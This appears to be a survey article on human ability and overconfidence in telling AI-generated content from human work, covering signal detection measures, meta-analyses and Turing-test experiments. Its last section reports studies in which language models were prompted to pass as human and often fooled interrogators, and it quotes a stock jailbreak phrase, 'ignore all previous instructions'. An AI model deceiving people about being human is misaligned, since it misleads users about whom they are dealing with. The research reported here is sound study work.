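# Human ability and overconfidence in telling machine-generated content from human work

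## How is the ability to tell machine work from human work measured?

Generative AI systems are programs that produce text, pictures, video, speech or music on request. Their output now appears in student essays, restaurant reviews, news feeds and job applications, often without a label, so people have to judge whether a person or a machine made it. Teachers and journal reviewers do this as part of their work, while most people do it in passing as they scroll. Many experiments have tested how often people judge correctly. These experiments are based on the imitation game, proposed by the mathematician Alan Turing in 1950, in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with unseen partners and tries to pick out the machine.

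Knowing whether a person or a machine made something is different from knowing whether it is good or true. A person can write a false report and a machine can write an accurate one, and someone who is good at recognizing machine prose may be no good at spotting falsehoods.

Published results on the narrower question of whether a person or a machine made something disagree widely. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) called the earlier studies "incomparable in almost every aspect". Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how each team set the task and chose the items.

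### Variants of the task

In the simplest design, participants see one item at a time and judge whether a person or a machine made it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, used data from 1,667 adults who had each judged 20 face portraits, ten of them real photographs, by pressing a button marked REAL or AI. Some researchers ask for a rating instead. Participants in *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) rated how likely it was that AI had made each post.

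Other designs show the judge a human item next to a machine item and ask which is which. Psychologists call this two-alternative forced choice, and *TRIG* (2026), a paper on the realism of generated images, traces it to Gustav Fechner's work in the 1860s. Someone rating single pictures may grow stricter as the session goes on, and choosing between two avoids this problem because the judge doesn't use a rating scale. The drawback is that the judge knows exactly one of the two items is machine-made, which people don't know about the essays and photographs they see in ordinary life.

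People usually do better when they judge two items side by side than when they judge one at a time. In *Can human intelligence safeguard against artificial intelligence?*, Chein, Martinez and Barone (2024) tested the same people in both formats. Participants were right 57% of the time on single texts and 78% of the time on pairs of social media comments. The single texts were general-interest and science pieces, however, so the gap could come from the format, the material or both.

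The wording of the question also affects how well people score. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed each of 1,920 people a pair of answers to a question about a short story, one written by a person and one by GPT-5, a language model from OpenAI. Half the people were asked to pick the machine's answer and half the human's. These tasks are logically equivalent, since picking one answer identifies the other. Yet on d′, a measure of sensitivity where zero means no ability to tell the answers apart, people looking for the machine's answer scored 0.77 and people looking for the human's scored 0.27.

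In a live conversation, the judge can ask questions and the partner can adapt, so no two judges see the same item. Participants in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) worked online with human and AI teammates, then labelled each one "AI", "Human" or "Not sure". The researchers left the "Not sure" answers out of the sensitivity score, which is defensible but means that the score covers only the cases in which participants answered "AI" or "Human".

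Judges' accuracy may also depend on whether they know a machine could be involved. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026), a review of recent studies, reports an experiment by Kober and colleagues in which 21 women held conversations through virtual avatars. Those who knew that their partner might be a chatbot were right 85% of the time, and those who did not know were right 52% of the time. With so few people the exact figures mean little, but the direction is plausible. This matters for nearly every other experiment, because asking "human or AI?" alerts participants to the possibility of AI, so the results don't show how often people would suspect a machine without being asked.

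For these reasons, scores of 57% on single texts, 78% on pairs and 85% in a conversation with a warning measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show which kind of content is hardest to judge.

### Hits, false alarms and leaning

Scoring starts from two proportions. The hit rate is the share of machine-made items that a judge correctly calls machine-made. The false alarm rate is the share of human-made items that the judge wrongly calls machine-made. Accuracy combines them into the share of all judgments that are correct. When half the items are machine-made, it equals 0.5 + (hit rate − false alarm rate)/2, a formula from University of Birmingham notes on signal detection.

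Suppose two invented judges each read 100 machine-written and 100 human-written essays.

| Judge | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Accuracy | Sensitivity (d′) | Response bias (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 60% | 60% | 0.59 | −0.55 |
| B | 40% | 20% | 60% | 0.59 | +0.55 |

Both get 120 of the 200 essays right. But judge A accuses 60 of the 100 honest writers, and judge B lets 60 of the 100 machine essays through. No school would regard the two as interchangeable, and the accuracy figure cannot tell them apart. (How many of their accusations would be false in practice also depends on the base rate, the share of machine-made items in the pile.)

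The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out for psychologists. The theory supposes that every item leaves the judge with some impression of how machine-like it is. Machine-made items leave a stronger impression on average, but the two ranges overlap. The judge settles on a cut-off and answers "machine" to everything above it. Sensitivity is the distance between the averages of the two ranges, in units of their spread:

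d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.25 and z(80%) is 0.84, while z(40%) is −0.25 and z(20%) is −0.84. Judge A's d′ is therefore 0.84 − 0.25 and judge B's is −0.25 − (−0.84), both of which equal 0.59. Response bias, the tendency to favour one answer whatever the item, is c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]. A negative c means the judge favours "machine", and a positive c means the judge favours "human". A judge with no response bias is right about 69% of the time at a d′ of 1, 84% at 2 and 93% at 3.

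A strong bias toward either answer lowers accuracy, even when the judge is good at telling real from generated. Kim and colleagues gave the same portraits to AI models, and one of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, separated real from generated faces with a sensitivity (d′) of 3.41, against 2.33 for adults in their twenties. Yet its accuracy was 88.6%, almost the same as their 88.5%, because it called almost a quarter of the real photographs AI. With the same sensitivity and no bias, it would have scored about 96%.

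Scoring sensitivity (d′) and bias (c) separately is most useful when something might have changed only people's bias toward one answer. The intelligence analysts in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) trained on 50 AI images and only 7 real ones. This might only have made them more likely to answer "AI", which would raise both hits and false alarms, so the researchers checked d′ and c as well as accuracy. Raw accuracy can also mislead when a test has unequal numbers of real and generated items. Each participant in *Human vs. AI* (2024) saw 20 real photographs and 40 generated images, so someone who answered "AI" every time would have scored 67%.

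d′ has weak spots of its own. It is free of bias only if both ranges of impressions follow a bell curve with the same spread, and Stanislaw and Todorov point out that plain yes-or-no answers cannot test this, whereas graded ratings can. Perfect scores are a nuisance too, because z(100%) is infinite. Researchers usually add half a count to each cell to get round it, and the patch is not always small: Claude Fable 5 had caught every AI image, and the correction brought its d′ down from 5.50 to 3.41.

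The theory also predicts how much pairs help. Let Φ be the inverse of z, so that it turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. A judge with no leaning should get Φ(d′/2) of single items right and Φ(d′/√2) of pairs, because a pair supplies two impressions to compare. Chein and colleagues measured a d′ of 0.40 on single texts, which predicts about 58% correct on single texts and 61% on pairs, but they observed 78% on pairs. Most of the jump must therefore come from the comments being easier to judge, or from some benefit of comparison that the simple theory leaves out. The same arithmetic makes d′ hard to compare between the two designs. Zhao and colleagues report the plain difference of z values from paired trials, which on the standard theory is about 1.4 times as large as a single-item d′ for the same judge.

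### Confidence

Many experimenters also ask judges how sure they are. Calibration is how closely judges' stated confidence matches the share of answers they get right at that confidence level. When a well-calibrated judge says 80%, the answer is right 80% of the time. Calibration error is the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, ignoring its direction and weighted by the number of answers at each level. Overconfidence means that average confidence exceeds average accuracy. Resolution is how much more confident a judge is when right than when wrong. A judge can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, as shown by two more invented judges who each give 100 answers and get 60 right.

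| Judge | Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Confidence minus share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 70% | 50 | 20 | 40% | +30 points |
| C | 90% | 50 | 40 | 80% | +10 points |
| D | 50% | 50 | 30 | 60% | −10 points |
| D | 70% | 50 | 30 | 60% | +10 points |

Judge C has an average confidence of 80%, is overconfident by 20 points, and has a calibration error of 20 points. But C's resolution is good, because the surer answers are right twice as often as the less sure ones. Anyone who knew this could act on C's 90% answers and set the others aside. Judge D is not overconfident on average and has a calibration error of only 10 points, but D's confidence doesn't help anyone decide which answers to trust.

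*How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives a more extreme example, in which a person states 90% confidence for every right answer and 80% for every wrong one, but gets only 60% right. This person is severely overconfident, yet their confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. The paper also describes the Brier score, the average squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which combines calibration and resolution into one number. Judges C and D both score 0.25, as would somebody who said 50% every time, so the Brier score doesn't distinguish between them, just as accuracy didn't distinguish between judges A and B.

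Researchers also use the word overconfidence for several different things. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured three of them in 973 American adults, who each watched 18 short videos. Overestimation is expecting a higher score than one gets, overplacement is ranking oneself too high among other people, and overprecision is being too certain about particular answers. On average, participants ranked themselves about 13 percentile points too high, but their average expected score was almost the same as their average actual score. However, the lowest-scoring quarter expected 59% and got 45%, while the top quarter expected 64% and got 82%. Some of this pattern is luck, since with only 18 videos chance alone would scatter scores by about 11 percentage points around the mean, and the actual scatter was 14. Sorting people by score puts many of the unlucky in the bottom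 group, which makes them look more overconfident than they are.

These calculations need confidence stated as a probability, but many experimenters collect a rating from 1 to 7 instead. Fleming and Lau note that a rating of 4 has little meaning outside its experiment, whereas anyone can check a stated 70% against results. People also use such scales differently. *Reverse engineering of metacognition* repeats an old observation that some observers are nearly always fairly confident and others seldom are.

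Converting confidence ratings to percentages does not settle whether people are overconfident, because the result depends on what the lowest rating means. In the Czech experiment of Milička and colleagues, participants without feedback gave an average confidence rating of 4.3 out of 7 and were right 55% of the time. If 1 stands for 0% and 7 for 100%, their average confidence was 55%, almost exactly the same as their accuracy. If 1 stands for 50%, because a pure guess between two texts is right half the time, their average confidence was about 78% and they were overconfident by more than 20 points. The data do not show which reading is correct. The ratings can still show whether people are right more often when they feel surer. These participants were not, and when they gave a rating of 7 they were right less than half the time, which is overconfidence on either reading.

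Percentage scales have a milder form of the same problem. Xue and colleagues let people state their confidence as anything from 0% to 100%. Someone who enters 10% when choosing between two answers probably means that they are guessing, not that they are almost certainly wrong, but taking the 10% literally makes them look underconfident.

### The choice of items

A detection score depends on which items people are shown. Adults in the portrait data of Kim and colleagues recognized 88.9% of the faces from Google's Imagen 3 as generated and 80.4% of those from ChatGPT-4o, although both generators had worked from the same 70 photographs. The difference can be much larger: Ramos reports a study by Högemann and colleagues in which people recognized 63.7% of generated pictures overall but 29% of those from a generator called FLUX.1-dev. A single figure for "AI images" is an average over the generators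 the researchers included, and a new generator can make it outdated within months.

How researchers generate and select the material also matters. Milička and colleagues gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of a human text, asked it to continue in the same manner and style, and then cut both its continuation and the real author's to about 100 words. This removes differences of topic and makes the task hard. Zhao and colleagues kept only correct answers, so that nobody could identify an answer as human or machine from a mistake about the story. To compare prompts, *Human vs. AI* used short prompts for half of its generated images and long prompts for the other half. Chein and colleagues found that people identified longer AI texts more accurately than shorter ones.

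The hand-picking of test items is easy to overlook. Xue and colleagues made clips with three video generators, screened them for realism, tried 58 candidate videos on a pilot group and kept 42, partly based on how difficult each had proved. They also removed the sound. Screening removes the botched clips that everyone would recognise as machine-made. This is the right way to test people against a deceiver who publishes only the best of many attempts, but it probably underestimates how well they judge whatever appears in their feeds.

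A more basic problem is that all these scores assume each item was made by either a person or a machine, when much real work is made by both. A student may draft an essay and have a chatbot polish it, or an editor may cut generated footage into filmed footage. Xue and colleagues list such mixing as a limitation of their findings. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), judges took AI rephrasings for human writing, which the paper counts as a failure to tell the two apart. But a rephrased text keeps much of its first author's content, so the judges were arguably half right. To score answers about mixed work, someone must decide how much machine help turns a human text into a machine text, and a different decision would make some of the wrong answers right.

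### Scores near 50%

Researchers often conclude that people do no better than chance because the 95% confidence interval around their accuracy includes 50%. But the interval is the range of true values compatible with the data, so every other value in it also remains possible. Ramos computed intervals from the number of raters in each study. In a study of training plans for runners, six raters were 67% accurate, which gives an interval of roughly 30% to 90%. By this method, the study does not show that the raters did better than chance, but it does not rule out that they were fairly skilled either.

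The number of raters can understate how much evidence a study has, since each rater may have judged many items, but treating every judgment as independent overstates it, because errors by one person, or about one picture, tend to be correlated. To account for this correlation, Kim and colleagues resampled whole sets of portraits that shared a face. They attribute a non-significant difference between two AI models to limited statistical power and don't take it as evidence that the models are equal. Likewise, accuracy that doesn't differ significantly from chance doesn't show that people are guessing. To show that, a researcher has to set a margin in advance, such as 45% to 55%, and collect enough answers for the whole 95% confidence interval to fall inside it. Even if the answers are independent and exactly half are right, that takes close to 400 judgments.

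Even a narrow interval around 50% would describe only the group's average accuracy. Milička and colleagues found several participants who, without feedback, were repeatedly wrong, apparently because they held to a mistaken strategy. A person who is wrong 80% of the time separates the two kinds of text rather well but has the labels backwards. Averaging such people's scores with those of good judges can give a group score near 50% even when hardly anyone is guessing.

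People can judge poorly even when machine and human work differ in detectable ways. Zhao and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to twelve features of the answers in their experiment, including punctuation and typing errors. The model distinguished GPT-5's answers from the human ones 92.5% of the time. When GPT-5 judged the same pairs, it reached a d′ of about 2 under both wordings of the question, while the human judges scored 0.77 and 0.27.

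## How often are people right, taking the studies together?

When reviewers combine the published experiments, they find that people are right somewhat more than half the time. They disagree about whether this is better than chance, partly because many studies are small and partly because reviewers compare different measures with the same 50% baseline.

### The meta-analysis of 56 papers

A meta-analysis combines the results of earlier studies into a weighted average. The largest one on this subject is by Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*. They searched the literature in June and October 2024 and found 56 papers, with 86,155 participants in all, that had tested people on high-quality fakes. They counted generated text as a deepfake, along with pictures, sound and video. Some papers gave percentages and others gave odds ratios or d′, so the team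 pooled each kind of measure separately. The percentages produced these averages:

| Medium | Results pooled | Average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 8 | 62.1% | 38.2% to 83.2% |
| Video | 26 | 57.3% | 47.8% to 66.6% |
| Images | 18 | 53.2% | 42.1% to 64.6% |
| Text | 15 | 52.0% | 37.4% to 65.9% |
| All media | 67 | 55.5% | 48.9% to 62.1% |

Every interval includes 50%, and Diel and colleagues concluded that detection was not significantly above chance. An earlier version, *As good as chance*, made the stronger claim that performance was "consistently at chance level". The later wording is better. The audio interval is compatible with people catching anywhere from two in five fakes to four in five, which is too wide a range to show that they are guessing.

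The paper uses the word accuracy for these figures, but they are hit rates, the share of fakes that people caught, so 50% doesn't always mean chance. It does only for people who answer "fake" half the time. Someone who ignores the items and answers "fake" to 35% of them will catch 35% of the fakes. Catching 55% of fakes therefore shows some skill (a d′ of about 0.5) if people also call 35% of real items fake, but none if they call 55% of real items fake.

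The odds ratios are harder to interpret. Their average was 0.64, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.79. Diel and colleagues translated this into a 39% chance of detecting a fake, which is worse than guessing and seems inconsistent with the 55.5%. Treating 0.64 as plain odds gives 39% (0.64 divided by 1.64), but an odds ratio compares two sets of odds. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) cites the meta-analysis as evidence that people find manipulated videos harder to identify than authentic ones. If the 0.64 is a comparison of that sort, the two figures are fairly consistent. Being right on 55.5% of fakes would then correspond to being right on about 66% of real items, for an overall accuracy of about 61%. This arithmetic is rough because the two averages may rest on different studies, but it suffices to make the 39% weak evidence that people do worse than chance.

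The d′ values would be the best guide. They did not differ significantly from chance either, but at most eight of the 137 pooled results can have been d′ values.

Diel and colleagues also pooled 15 results from attempts to improve performance, such as training with feedback, help from AI software, and "caricature", which exaggerates a fake's flaws. The average rose to 65.1%, with an interval from 55.2% to 74.5%. The whole interval is above 50%, but it overlaps with the interval for people without help. Greater suspicion alone could have raised the hit rate, and scores obtained with AI help partly reflect the software's ability.

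### Thirty studies from 2025 and 2026

Ramos reviewed more recent work in April 2026 and judged the 30 studies too different to pool. The review instead gives a 95% interval for each of 34 accuracy estimates (four studies supplied two each). Eight intervals lie entirely above 50%, one lies entirely below it, and 25 include it. Ramos concluded that people in general do not reliably beat chance.

The count is weak evidence for that conclusion. If nobody could tell machine work from human work, about one of the 34 intervals would be above 50% by chance, but eight were. The count does support the conclusion that most of these studies, taken individually, could not show an advantage over guessing.

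Many of the studies were unlikely to show better-than-chance accuracy, because Ramos based the intervals on the number of raters and 12 of the 30 studies had fewer than 25. A panel of 20 has to average about 72% to count as better than chance, and a panel of eight about 85%. A panel of two cannot qualify even with a perfect score. One such panel read personal statements for a physical therapy programme, and its two members recognized the AI-written ones with 97% and 99% accuracy. Those scores require dozens of judgments each, so the two raters were plainly not guessing. Still, the method has some merit, because we can learn very little from two raters about how other admissions staff would do.

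Ramos also sorted the studies by their researchers' conclusions, and judged that in 17 of them the researchers doubted people could beat chance. Two of the 17 are also among the eight with intervals above 50%. One is the avatar experiment by Kober and colleagues, where only the forewarned participants did well. The other is a study of cloned voices by Barrington and colleagues, who called people "poorly equipped" to recognize the clones. That description is consistent with above-chance accuracy, because a listener who is right two times in three would still be a poor safeguard against fraud.

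All three voice studies found accuracy above chance, compared with three of the seven image estimates and two of the 24 text estimates. Ramos takes this to mean that voices are easiest to judge and text is hardest. That may be true, but the voice studies had 36, 50 and 294 raters, and every image study had at least 34. Eleven of the 12 smallest panels judged text, and the twelfth judged phishing material in several media. Small panels rarely produce an interval entirely above 50%, so text would have looked harder in this count even if it were no harder to judge.

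The review is also incomplete. The database search returned 22,541 records, and Ramos screened the first 1,200 in order of relevance, stopping when the last 100 had yielded nothing eligible. Studies outside the review include *Chatbots versus retina specialists in answering real-world retina questions*, in which readers attributed 83.1% of 320 answers correctly and mistook only six of the 160 specialist answers for AI. Another, *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2026), tried to find the upper limit of human performance, and its 19 annotators averaged 87.6% on texts in nine languages. These two studies don't overturn a review of 30, but both concern text, where the review found the least ability.

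### Two large surveys across several media

Two surveys are big enough to avoid the small-panel problem, and each put the same questions to people about several media.

Frank, Herbert and colleagues (2023), in *A Representative Study on Human Detection of Artificially Generated Media Across Countries*, questioned 3,002 people in the USA, Germany and China between June and September 2022. They dropped people who finished unusually fast or slowly or who gave every item the same rating, which left 2,609. Each participant judged a single medium: 30 speech clips, 30 short news articles or 32 photographs of faces. Half the items were machine-made, and participants did not know the proportion. The speech came from a pair of programs called Tacotron 2 and HiFi-GAN, the faces from StyleGAN2, and the articles from GPT-3, an OpenAI language model older than ChatGPT. Average accuracy was as follows:

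| Medium | USA | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 50.6% | 59.2% | 51.7% |
| Images | 48.6% | 45.9% | 49.9% |
| Text | 51.5% | 54.5% | 52.5% |

Each figure comes from roughly 300 people, so the margin of error is about a point and a half at most. The Germans' 54.5% on text is therefore better than chance and their 45.9% on faces is worse, at least for these items. They may have scored high on audio because the generator was poor. Frank and colleagues thought the German clips sounded noisier and more "robotic" than the others.

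German participants rated 79% of the generated faces as human and 71% of the real ones, so they were detecting some difference but misinterpreting it. The faces came from an earlier study whose researchers had removed images with obvious flaws, so the generated ones were more convincing than StyleGAN2's typical output.

American and Chinese listeners had similar accuracy, and neither group could tell generated clips from real ones to any useful degree. The Americans were more likely to rate a clip as human, doing so for 72% of the generated clips and 74% of the real ones, compared with 55% and 58% for the Chinese listeners.

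Frank and colleagues concluded that most participants were guessing, and the spread of scores supports this for some groups. If people guessed independently on 30 items, the standard deviation of their scores would be at most about nine percentage points. It was 9.4 points for Americans judging text, close to that limit, but 14 for Germans judging audio, so some of those listeners must have been much better than others.

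Cooke, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *As Good as a Coin Toss*, tried to come closer to everyday conditions. Their 1,276 participants, who matched the US population in age and sex, scrolled through items laid out like a social media feed. The researchers asked them to browse at their usual speed and gave them no feedback. The 194 items included synthetic material made with commercial and open-source tools available before 2024, among them tools for face swapping, lip-syncing and voice cloning.

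Cooke and colleagues found an overall accuracy of 51.2%. Participants were right about 49.4% of images, 50.7% of silent videos, 53.7% of audio clips and 54.5% of videos with sound. They recognized 64.6% of the authentic items but only 38.8% of those with synthetic content, which gives a d′ of about 0.1 and shows a clear bias towards answering "authentic". The overall average is based on more than 124,000 judgments, so Cooke and colleagues have a much stronger case than the meta-analysis for saying that their participants were close to chance.

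Some kinds of item were a little easier than others. Accuracy was 46.6% for faces and 54.7% for landscapes. Thirty clips were shown both with and without sound, and accuracy was 55.9% with sound and 50.7% without. This gap may understate how much sound helped, because participants had four answers to choose from for clips with sound (the picture, the voice, both or neither was synthetic). If only the exact answer counted as right, guessing would have scored 25% on these clips.

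Language and age made modest differences. Participants were right 54.5% of the time when they were fluent in a clip's language and 51.3% when they were not. Older people did worse, especially on anything with sound, though age explained only about 4% of the variation between participants. Frank and colleagues found that demographic differences hardly mattered in the USA and China and mattered most among Germans judging audio. Their explanation is that age and education cannot affect accuracy when everyone is guessing.

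The two surveys disagree about prior knowledge. In the survey by Cooke and colleagues, people who called themselves highly familiar with synthetic media scored 51.9%, and people who had barely heard of it scored 51.1%. Frank and colleagues found a link between self-reported familiarity with deepfakes and people's answers in all three media, as well as links with general trust in others and with performance on a test of reflective thinking. Both surveys relied on participants' own reports of what they knew, which are a weak measure of knowledge.

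### The limits of an average

The dispute over "no better than chance" may have little to do with how well people perform. In a newer meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) pooled 36 studies of still pictures of faces, with 13,197 participants. They found an average accuracy of 56.1% and concluded that people do better than chance, while Diel and colleagues found an average of 55.5% and concluded that people do not. The first figure is accuracy on real and generated faces together, and the second is a hit rate, but both would be equally discouraging to anyone hoping to rely on human judgment. Even in experiments that tried to improve performance, accuracy on faces reached only 62.2%.

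Stockner and colleagues also found that results varied widely between studies, depending on the year, study quality, the type of deepfake and how participants answered. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, found similar variation across 40 studies of fakes that imitated real people and decided against pooling the results. When experimenters asked directly whether an item was fake, average accuracy ranged from 57.6% to 75.4%. When they waited for participants to mention a suspicion unprompted, detection ranged from 0% to 83.5%. In one of the studies, people recognized 91.3% of face swaps but 52.6% of lip-synced videos, a difference that the 72% average of the two figures would hide.

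Results from recent video experiments vary just as widely. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) were right 76% of the time, catching 72% of the deepfakes and accepting 79% of the real videos. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tested 110 people on clips from a standard research collection and found 63.3% accuracy at the first viewing. Accuracy in the earlier video studies listed in *Is this real?* ranges from 58% to 89%. Cooke and colleagues measured a lower 51% to 55%, which they suspect was due to the browsing conditions. Their clips were also only five or six seconds long. Nobody has varied the clips, the conditions and the judges separately on a large enough scale to show how much each affects accuracy.

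The averages show that ordinary people can't generally be trusted to notice machine-made content without help. They are much less useful for predicting a particular case. A 95% interval around a pooled average describes the uncertainty about the average, and when studies differ this much, the next study's result can easily fall outside it. Expert readers may do far better than the average, and people shown the output of a newer image generator may do worse. Frank and colleagues collected their data before ChatGPT existed, and the meta-analysis by Diel and colleagues includes nothing published after October 2024, so neither provides a figure for the generators of late 2026.

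## Can readers tell AI text from human text?

Experiments on machine-written text began before ChatGPT. Ordinary readers usually score close to 50%, and in several experiments they score below it because they mistake features of machine writing for signs of a human author.

### Early results with GPT-2 and GPT-3

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, tested GPT-2 and the much larger GPT-3, two OpenAI models that came before ChatGPT. They recruited 780 people in the USA through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and had each read five passages of just over 100 words. Each reader saw only one type of text (stories, local news or recipes), with human passages mixed with the output of one of the two models.

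Readers correctly judged whether a person or a machine wrote a passage 57.9% of the time when the machine text came from GPT-2, and 49.9% of the time when it came from GPT-3. Accuracy fell most for stories, from 62% to 48%. With 1,950 judgments for each model, the margin of error is about two points, so the readers in the GPT-3 test were close to guessing. They labeled about 36% of GPT-3's passages machine-made, and about 35% of the human ones.

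Clark and colleagues reviewed 150 explanations and found that readers cited spelling mistakes, formality and clarity as evidence for both human and machine authors. Readers of the same passage agreed about as often as they would have by chance. The researchers then gave each of 1,170 new readers one of three short lessons. The most effective lesson, three practice passages with the answers explained, raised accuracy to about 55%.

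### Poems, stories and social media posts

Readers of poems tend to make the same mistakes. Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, compared real poems with imitations by ChatGPT-3.5. According to Smithsonian magazine, 1,634 people each read ten poems, five by a well-known poet and five by ChatGPT in that poet's style. They were right 46.6% of the time, which is 3.4 points below chance, a gap far too large to be luck over 16,340 judgments. Participants attributed ChatGPT's poems to a person more often than the real ones, and PsyPost reported that the five poems they least often thought human were all by real poets.

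Porter and Machery think this happens because ChatGPT's poems are simpler. People who seldom read poetry understand them more easily and like them more, then assume that a poem they like is by a person. When a human poem is hard to follow, they assume a machine wrote something incoherent. A second experiment, with 696 people, fits this explanation. According to a press release from Nature Asia, people who knew nothing about the authorship rated ChatGPT's poems higher, while people who believed a poem was by AI rated it lower on 13 qualities, whoever had written it.

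Popularity with these readers doesn't make the poems good. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, judged them much more harshly. The choice of poets, who included Chaucer and Shakespeare, may also have exaggerated the effect. Their language is difficult for most modern readers, so people might be better at telling AI poems from new poems by living writers.

Holyoak (2026), in *Human versus artificial creativity*, asked two expert poets to tell a new human poem from one by GPT-5. Holyoak, a psychologist who also publishes poetry, took three and a half months to write 18 lines inspired by a speech in a television series. GPT-5 wrote 18 lines from the same speech in seconds. Both poets correctly identified GPT-5's version. Two people guessing would both be right one time in four, so the result is almost no evidence of how accurate experts are.

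Both experts explained their judgments by pointing to the more varied stanza forms in Holyoak's poem. They treated complexity as a sign of a human author, the opposite of what Porter and Machery's readers did. Holyoak suggests that experts and novices both attribute the poems they like to people, and differ only in what they like. If so, a machine that wrote complex verse might fool the experts too. One expert also said that a person could have written GPT-5's poem.

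People did better with stories in a Hungarian study by Szabó and colleagues, cited in Ramos's review. The 576 readers attributed 66% of the texts correctly, with a margin of error of about four points. Clark and colleagues' readers had scored 48% on GPT-3's stories five years earlier, so accuracy has not simply declined as models have improved. The two experiments used different languages, texts and readers, any of which could explain the difference.

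Results for social media conflict. Ramos reports that Saucier and colleagues asked 565 American students and other adults whether accounts belonged to bots or people. Participants performed at about chance level, and one of the study's two accuracy estimates is significantly below 50%. Chein and colleagues found 78% accuracy, but they used pairs of comments, so Saucier's result probably better reflects how well people do when scrolling through a feed. Restaurant reviews seem about as hard to judge; accuracy was 53% in one study that Ramos covers and about 50% in another.

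### Live conversation

A judge who can ask questions should have an advantage over one who can only read. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, tested this with 126 students at the University of California San Diego and 158 paid online participants. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose which was the person. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, which had a median length of eight messages.

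Jones and Bergen gave some of the language models a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with background such as recent news and the rules of the game. They told others to also act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They included ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could recognise a weak opponent. The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human.

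| Machine | Persona | Students | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Yes | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | No | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | No | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | No | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if interrogators were not significantly better than chance at picking the human, which is easier to achieve when there are few games. Students chose LLaMa with the persona as the human in 49 of 108 games, a result consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 45% to 64%.

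The result for GPT-4.5 with the persona is much firmer. Interrogators chose it over the real person in 185 of 254 games, so they were picking up a difference between the two but usually mistook the model for the human. Jones and Bergen discuss the objection that a machine is not indistinguishable from people if interrogators consistently judge it to be the human. They answer that some people also seem more human than others, and a machine can seem more human than most. They add that the human participants might have matched GPT-4.5 if they had also played an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

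The interrogators mostly made small talk (61% of games) or asked about opinions, feelings and experiences (50%). Only 12% of games included questions about knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had imagined. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst, perhaps because the models had learned from so much writing about being a person. Interrogators did best when they typed something bizarre or tried a "jailbreak", such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Few tried this, and those who did may already have been better judges, so the tactic itself may not have helped.

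Several people mistook ELIZA, a primitive chatbot, for the human because it was rude or sarcastic, which they didn't expect from an AI system. The most accurate verdicts often came from interrogators who judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something that an AI system would know.

Interrogators still often mistook AI for the human when they had more time. Jones and Bergen ran another 396 games of 15 minutes each with 205 online participants. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers gave the same persona to GPT-5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human in 59% of games, LLaMa in 56% and ELIZA in 17%. GPT-4.5 had reached 76% among online participants in the shorter games, but both the model and the time limit changed, so we can't tell which caused the drop.

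Without the persona, GPT-4.5 did not do significantly better than ELIZA. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen interpreted this to mean that models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. A test in Finland suggests that newer models can work this out. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) gave ChatGPT 5.2 a description of their experiment and had it write its own instructions for playing a person. Thirty-six judges then questioned one person and one copy of the model in Finnish and compared the answers side by side.

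Seventeen judges were right, 16 were wrong and three were too unsure to count. Segersven and Henttonen had expected the judges to do well, because AI companies have relatively little Finnish text to train on and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. The researchers concluded that the model had passed, but 17 right out of 33 is compatible with a true accuracy from about 35% to 67%.

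The judges' reasons suggest why they did no better. They gave a verdict and a reason after every question, for a total of 178 verdicts. Language misled them most, especially colloquial Finnish, and many more of the 58 verdicts based on language were wrong than right. Verdicts based on a respondent's memories, tastes or feelings were right slightly more often than wrong, as were the 24 based on what the judge knew about chatbots' weaknesses. These comparisons are tentative because the two researchers at first disagreed about how to classify 39% of the verdicts. However, slang was also part of the persona that worked so well in San Diego. Informality is poor evidence that a writer is human, since anyone can ask a model to write informally.

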